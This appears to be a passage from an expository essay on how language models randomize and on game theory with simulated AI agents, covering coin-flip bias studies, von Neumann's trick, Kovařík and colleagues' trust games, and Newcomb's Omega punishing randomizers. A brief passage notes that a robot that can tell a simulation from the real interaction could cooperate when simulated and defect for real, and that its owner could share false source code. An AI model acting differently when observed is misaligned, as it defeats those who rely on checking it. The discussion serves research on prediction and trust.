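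A setting called temperature changes the odds before the draw. Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 0.7 and tails 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the software uses these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares both numbers and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the chance of heads to 84%, and at zero it always picks heads. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the chance to 60%. Whoever runs the model usually chooses this setting, so a model simulating a fair coin doesn't fully control its own odds.

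Tests of whether language models can choose randomly on request are not encouraging. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked several models for random numbers, varying the range, the temperature and the language of the request. The models often gave much the same answer repeatedly, and the answer they favoured depended on the model and the language. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, gave similar results, so reasoning apparently didn't make its answers random.

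*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on three tasks with very different numbers of options:

| Task | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 2 | several models close to even in one language, but almost always the same side in another |
| Pick a whole number from −10 to 10 | 21 | most models favour 3 and 7, with either sign |
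| Make up a four-digit PIN | 10,000 | most models close to uniform |

On the PIN task, most models scored above 0.87 on the benchmark's measure of randomness, and Qwen 3.6 reached 0.99 in both languages. Surprisingly, models choose more evenly among 10,000 options than between two. A model that has to toss a coin unaided could therefore make up a PIN and count an even number as heads. If its PINs are close to uniform, this should be much fairer than choosing heads or tails directly.

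The coin results matter most for the problems in the preceding sections because those problems mainly involve two options. A model that nearly always says heads in a given language is about as predictable in that language as an agent with no coin. Producing a more even mix of heads and tails in another language doesn't help unless the model can identify which language to use.

A model may also describe its choice as random when it isn't. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined this in tests of social bias, in which a model has to choose between two options and sometimes explains that it picked one at random. If this were true, it would pick each kind of option about half the time. Across five collections of questions, one model picked one kind of option between 70% and 98% of the time, and another did so between 65% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to "provide a random answer"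 made little difference, and most kept a strong preference.

These questions are harder to answer at random than a coin toss, because the model may be biased towards or against the meanings of the options. One-boxing and two-boxing also have meanings, and a model trained on a lot of text about Newcomb's problem is probably biased towards one of them. Asking it to "pick a box at random" may therefore be more like the bias tests than like a coin toss.

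### Correcting the odds, or using a tool

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) proposes a method called verbalized rejection sampling to reduce the bias in language models' coin flips. In ordinary rejection sampling, a program draws from a source with the wrong odds and discards some of the draws so that the rest have the right odds. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, for example, keeping every tails and three out of every seven heads leaves equal numbers of each on average. The verbalized version describes this procedure to a language model in words.

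An older trick, due to the mathematician John von Neumann, works even if nobody knows the bias. The agent tosses the biased coin twice. It counts heads then tails as heads, and tails then heads as tails. If both tosses land the same way, it starts again. If the coin lands heads with probability b, each of the two results that count has probability b(1 − b), so the outcome is exactly fair. With a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, this takes about six tosses on average.

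The trick requires the tosses to be independent. If a model makes both tosses in one conversation, the first is in its context when it makes the second, so it may alternate. Separate runs would avoid this, but a model that always outputs heads would never produce a useful pair. Even if the final odds are fair, the draws come from the software's pseudorandom generator, so a predictor with the seed can foresee them all.

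More simply, a model that can run programs can call a random-number generator, so that its own bias in choosing words no longer affects the toss. The quality of the randomness then depends on the tool, so the differences between a known seed, a secret seed and a hardware source also apply here.

But the model still has to choose the right odds and act on the result, and its habits can affect either step. Suppose it requests a fair coin toss and tosses once more whenever tails comes up. It will then end with heads 75% of the time, even though each toss is fair. A predictor that knows about this habit will treat the model as randomizing 75–25. Software that automatically carries out the first result would prevent this, much like the machine that reads the coins and hands over the right boxes.

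The precision an agent needs depends on the problem. A slightly biased coin toss still helps in matching pennies, but against a Newcomb predictor with a threshold at one half, an agent loses the million if its probability of one-boxing falls below the threshold. A model that can control its odds only to within 20 percentage points should aim to one-box with probability at least 0.7. If it hits 0.7, it gains about $300 on average on top of the million, compared with $490 for an agent accurate enough to aim for 0.51.

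People also have trouble choosing randomly by intuition, as Aaronson found with his key-guessing program. Coronado-Blázquez thinks language models reproduce human biases from their training data. Aaronson's program exploited patterns in a long series of one person's choices, but a model can be predictable on its first toss because it tends to give the same answer in every new conversation.

Scriven was more optimistic about people, and thought they could fairly easily invent a mental or physical procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel. Neal's method of adding up the digits of a phone number is one such procedure. A model can follow procedures too, but a predictor that has the model can do something it can't do with a person. It can run the model a thousand times on the same question, see which procedure it tends to invent, and look up the phone number in advance.

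## What if the predictor chooses how to respond?

A predictor with something of its own to gain or lose can decide whether to pay for a prediction and how to respond to it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games with such a predictor. Bob sends a robot, which could be any AI agent, to act for him. Alice, the predictor, can pay to simulate the robot before she deals with it.

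*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Newcomb's problem as a variant of these games in which the predictor isn't strategic but follows a fixed rule, such as always simulating the agent and then making the best reply.

### Two kinds of simulation

In pure-strategy simulation, Alice learns which act the robot will perform. In mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only the probability of each act.

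Suppose the robot plays rock-paper-scissors and uses a random number generator to pick each move with probability one third. Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help Alice, because she learns only that the odds are equal, but with pure-strategy simulation she wins every time.

Suppose Bob instead draws lots among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Both kinds of simulation then reveal the move, because the draw is already over when Alice examines the robot. To hide the move from a mixed-strategy simulator, the robot itself has to randomize.

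### A loan that falls through

Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a profit of $40,000. If she trusts it, it can cooperate and split the profit, or defect and keep her money. These are the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

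Without simulation, Bob earns more by defecting whenever Alice trusts the robot, so she walks out and neither earns anything. Trusting is like filling the box in Newcomb's problem, cooperating is like one-boxing, and defecting is like two-boxing.

Now let Alice pay $2,000 for mixed-strategy simulation. If she learns that the robot cooperates with probability x, trusting it is worth

20x − 100(1 − x) = 120x − 100.

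This is zero at x = 100/120, or 83.3%. To recover the $2,000 as well, x must be at least 102/120, or 85%. Once she has simulated, her best reply is therefore a threshold rule, which here follows from her own payoffs. A predictor would have a threshold at one half if it lost exactly as much by trusting a defector as it gained by trusting a cooperator.

If Alice trusts the robot, Bob earns 100 − 80x thousand dollars on average. That is $20,000 if the robot always cooperates, $32,000 at 85%, and $33,333 at 83.3%. Bob can go down to 83.3%, or slightly above it if Alice breaks ties against him, even though Alice loses money by simulating when the rate is below 85%. This works because she has already spent the $2,000 when she decides whether to trust the robot. At 84%, for example, trusting it is worth $800 to her and walking out is worth nothing, so she trusts it, although she ends up $1,200 worse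 off than if she had never simulated.

Whatever Alice does, Bob does at least as well if he replaces any robot above 83.3% with one at exactly 83.3%. He can also replace any robot below 83.3% with one that always defects, because Alice would walk out on either if she simulated. She gains nothing by trusting an 83.3% robot and loses by trusting one that always defects, so simulation can never earn back its cost. Alice can foresee all this, so she won't pay to simulate. If she trusted the robot without simulating, Bob would send one that always defects, so she walks out, just as she would if simulation didn't exist.

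The same shading gained the agent up to $500 against an Omega with a threshold at one half, but here it loses Bob the whole deal. Omega predicts everybody, whether or not it is worth the trouble. If simulation were free, there would be an equilibrium in which Alice always simulates and Bob earns $33,333. Alice's share in that equilibrium is zero, so a charge of one dollar is enough to destroy it. Bob could offer to pay the charge, but Kovařík and colleagues doubt that he could make simulation completely free, because Alice would always be tempted to do a less careful analysis and keep some of the money.

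### If Alice can foresee the act

With pure-strategy simulation, shading doesn't help Bob, because Alice trusts the robot exactly when it will cooperate. But she can't simulate every time, because Bob would then always send a cooperative robot, and she could save $2,000 by trusting it without simulating. If she always did that, he would send a robot that defects.

In equilibrium, Alice and Bob both randomize. Suppose Bob's robot defects with probability d and Alice simulates it with probability s. Simulating costs Alice $2,000 and saves her $100,000 if the robot defects, so she is indifferent when 100d = 2 (in thousands of dollars), which gives d = 2%. A cooperative robot always earns Bob $20,000, while a defector earns him $100,000 only if Alice doesn't simulate, so he is indifferent when 100(1 − s) = 20, which gives s = 80%. Alice makes $17,600 on average and Bob makes $20,000.

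Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 paper uses slightly different numbers. Cooperation pays each player $25,000, a defecting AI takes $150,000, and simulation costs Alice $7,000. The AI then defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times out of six. On average, Alice makes $16,250 and the AI makes $25,000.

Making simulation cheaper doesn't make Alice use it more. If the cost fell from $2,000 to $1,000, she would still simulate 80% of the time, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent. His robot, however, would defect only 1% of the time. The bad equilibrium also remains. If Bob's robot defects at least 90% of the time, simulation isn't worth $2,000 and Alice walks out.

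The 2023 paper includes a general theorem about games in which trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit in advance to a single action. Except in some cases with ties, pure-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium in these games that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

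Bob can make $20,000 if Alice can foresee his robot's act, and nothing if she can foresee only the odds. He would therefore benefit from giving up private randomness, for example by sending a robot without a random number generator or by giving Alice the seed. But it is hard to convince Alice that he has done so. Kovařík and colleagues note that the simulated party might share false source code or change the code afterwards. The robot must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction, since otherwise it could cooperate in the simulation and not in the real interaction.

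### Partial trust

Mixed-strategy simulation does help if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. With this partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses $25,000 and Bob gains $25,000.

Full trust is still worth 120x − 100 to Alice, and partial trust is worth 35x − 25. They are equal when 85x = 75, so x is about 88.2%. If Bob lets the robot's cooperation rate fall below this, Alice switches to partial trust, and his payoff drops from about $29,400 to about $11,800. He therefore has a reason to stop at 88.2%. At that rate both kinds of trust are worth about $5,900 to her, which is more than the cost of simulation.

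Bob can't always send this robot, because Alice would then have nothing to learn by simulating it. In the equilibrium Kovařík and colleagues describe, he usually sends it but sometimes sends one that always defects, and Alice either simulates or gives partial trust without simulating. The payoffs imply that Bob sends the defector 8% of the time, because simulation then saves Alice an average of $2,000 (8% of $25,000), which is exactly what it costs. They also imply that Alice simulates about 31% of the time.

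The table shows average payoffs in the equilibria described so far, in thousands of dollars:

| Game | What Alice can learn | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust or none | the odds | 0 | 0 |
| Full trust or none | the act | 17.6 | 20 |
| Partial trust available | the odds | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| Partial trust available | the act | 17.6 | 20 |

Partial trust saves the deal because Bob shades only until Alice is about to switch to her next best option, so she gets only what that option is worth. In the first game, that option was walking out, which is worth nothing.

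Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version for games with several levels of trust. If mixed-strategy simulation is cheap enough, it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it, under two conditions. First, some lower level of trust must offer Alice a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust does. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. Lending half the money on the original terms wouldn't help, because she would gain 10 or lose 50 and so break even at the same 83.3% cooperation rate as with full trust. Second, full trust must be valuable enough to Bob. Otherwise he might prefer a robot that cooperates just often enough to keep partial trust. In this example, that robot would cooperate 71.4% of the time and earn him about $14,300.

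It also matters that the robot can't tell which kind of trust it has received. If it could, Bob would send a robot that always defects under partial trust and cooperates 83.3% of the time under full trust, and Alice would again have nothing to gain. Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the robot sees Alice's move before it acts. They assume that the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both. Such a robot can respond as harshly as possible to every move except one, and to that one just generously enough to leave Alice with the minimum she could have guaranteed herself anyway. The result also covers the original trust game, because the robot's choice matters there only once Alice has trusted it.

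### Choosing a venture and keeping a password

Simulation can also help players who must agree on what to do before they can trust each other. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice and Bob's robot each pick one of two ventures or opt out. They get nothing if they pick different ventures, and opting out gives 1. If they pick the same one, they play a trust game. Each side gets 20 if they cooperate, but if the robot defects, Bob gets 40 and Alice loses 99. If Alice walks out at that stage, Bob loses 99 and she gets 10 in one venture or 9 in the other.

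Without simulation, the robot would defect, so Alice would walk out, and both players prefer to opt out at the start. With mixed-strategy simulation, there is an equilibrium in which Bob usually sends his robot to Alice's favourite venture and sometimes to his own, and Alice pays to find out which. The robot defects 8% or 9% of the time, just often enough to leave her indifferent between trusting it and walking out. But walking out is worth 9 or 10 to her here, so she still profits if simulation costs little. The general theorem requires that the players prefer different ventures and that Bob would lose enough if Alice walked out.

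This equilibrium is fragile. Bob's favourite pays him 21.85 if Alice has simulated and nothing if she hasn't, while Alice's favourite always pays him 21.68, so she has to simulate about 99% of the time to keep him indifferent. Kovařík and colleagues warn that if Bob went to his favourite too often, Alice would always simulate. Bob would then always go there, Alice would no longer have a reason to simulate, and both would end up opting out.

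In both versions of the loan game, Bob does better if Alice can foresee his act than if she can learn only the odds, but this can change if he has something to hide. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice and Bob can start a business that earns them 100 each, and Bob then puts his profit in an account with a random four-letter password. If Alice guesses the password, she ends up with 200 and he ends up with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail and her payoff is −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try. But if she could easily use pure-strategy simulation, she could foresee the password and steal the money. Bob would expect this and refuse to start the business, leaving both of them worse off.

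With mixed-strategy simulation, she would learn only that Bob picks his password at random. Kovařík and colleagues add such a password to the game with partial trust to prove that mixed-strategy simulation makes both players better off in some games where pure-strategy simulation doesn't. Bob's ideal robot would let her predict whether it will cooperate but not what its password is.

Being able to predict can hurt the predictor even when nobody has a secret. In one game in the 2023 paper, Alice earns 2 and Bob earns 1 if she can't simulate him. If she can, there is another equilibrium in which he picks a different move, and her best reply gives her 1 and him 2. This can happen even if simulation is free and optional. Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation helps is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large game.

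### Could Alice refuse robots that randomize?

Both papers assume that after simulating, Alice does whatever is best for her at that point, so she never carries out a threat that would cost her money. In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption in later work. Simple arithmetic with the same payoffs shows that dropping it makes a large difference in the trust game, though this result isn't from either paper.

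Suppose Alice can bind herself to walk out on any robot that randomizes, which is Nozick's penalty in another form. A robot that randomizes earns Bob nothing if she simulates it, and less than one that always defects if she trusts it blindly. Bob's only sensible choices are a robot that always cooperates and one that always defects, and Alice can tell those apart with mixed-strategy simulation. She gets $17,600 and he gets $20,000, the same as if she could foresee the act, so her threat against Bob benefits them both.

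A slightly less strict rule works almost as well. If Alice allows for slips by accepting any robot that cooperates at least 99% of the time, she makes about $16,400 and Bob makes $20,800.

But the strict rule requires her to turn down a deal worth $18,800 if she simulates a robot and finds that it cooperates 99% of the time. If this is the only deal she will ever make, she would rather accept it, and Bob knows that. Her threat to refuse becomes believable if other owners are watching. Suppose that giving in once would show all of them that she doesn't mean it, and that she would then lose every later deal. Each of those deals is worth $17,600 to her, so she should refuse if she stands to lose at least two of them.

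### When should Omega punish randomizers?

The same question arises for Omega if we give it a goal. *Cheating Omega* suggests that Omega wants to cause one-boxing and needs an accurate record so that players will believe its predictions. The post asks, but doesn't answer, whether Omega should then leave the box empty for people who use quantum coins, even though this makes its predictions less accurate.

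Whether punishment improves Omega's accuracy depends on p, the probability of one-boxing, and on how many players the punishment deters. This assumes that an empty box counts as a prediction of two-boxing, and that anyone Omega deters becomes a sure one-boxer, whom it predicts correctly. The last column gives the share of players with a given p that Omega must deter for punishment to improve its accuracy, which is (2p − 1)/p.

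| p | Right if the box is full | Right if the box is empty | Player's gain over sure one-boxing if the box is full | Share Omega must deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 49% | $490 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 25% | $250 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 1% | $10 | 99% |

Punishment reduces Omega's accuracy least against the players who gain most from randomizing, because Omega could hardly predict them anyway. Against someone who takes both boxes once in a hundred times, Omega gives up a nearly certain prediction to prevent a gain of $10. An Omega that cares about its record should therefore punish players whose probability of taking only the opaque box is close to one half, and tolerate those whose probability is close to 1.

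Omega doesn't have to punish randomizing every time either. Randomizing with p above one half gains less than $500, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the box empty, which costs $1,000 on average, outweighs the gain. This barely affects Omega's accuracy. A commenter on *Cheating Omega* described something similar in nuclear strategy, where a country can't credibly threaten to start a war deliberately but can create a situation in which war might break out by chance. Mirroring also deters randomizing without ruining a player who might slip once in a million times, so an Omega that wants people to take one box has little reason to use the full penalty.

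All this assumes that players know how Omega will respond. A player who plays repeatedly can find out, and the post compares that case to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the player randomizes in one game, Omega can leave the box empty in the next, which would cost the player more than the $490 gained by randomizing.

According to the post, many players who each play once will create a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains a little by overusing it. The resource here is Omega's record. Suppose Omega never punishes and everybody plays p = 0.51. The box is then always full, and anyone who studies the record will see that people who took both boxes got $1,001,000. Some later players will do the same. Omega will foresee this and leave the box empty for them, so they will get only $1,000. The early players gain an average of $490 each, while these later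 players each lose almost $1 million.

Punishment makes the record harder to read in another way, because when a randomizer takes one box and finds it empty, the result looks like an ordinary mistake by Omega. A 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment would hardly show up. Omega could deal with this by announcing its rule and publishing the p it found for each player next to the result. Later players could then see that only randomizers found the box empty after taking it alone. They could also check the published probabilities, because about 51% of the players listed at 0.51 should have taken one box.
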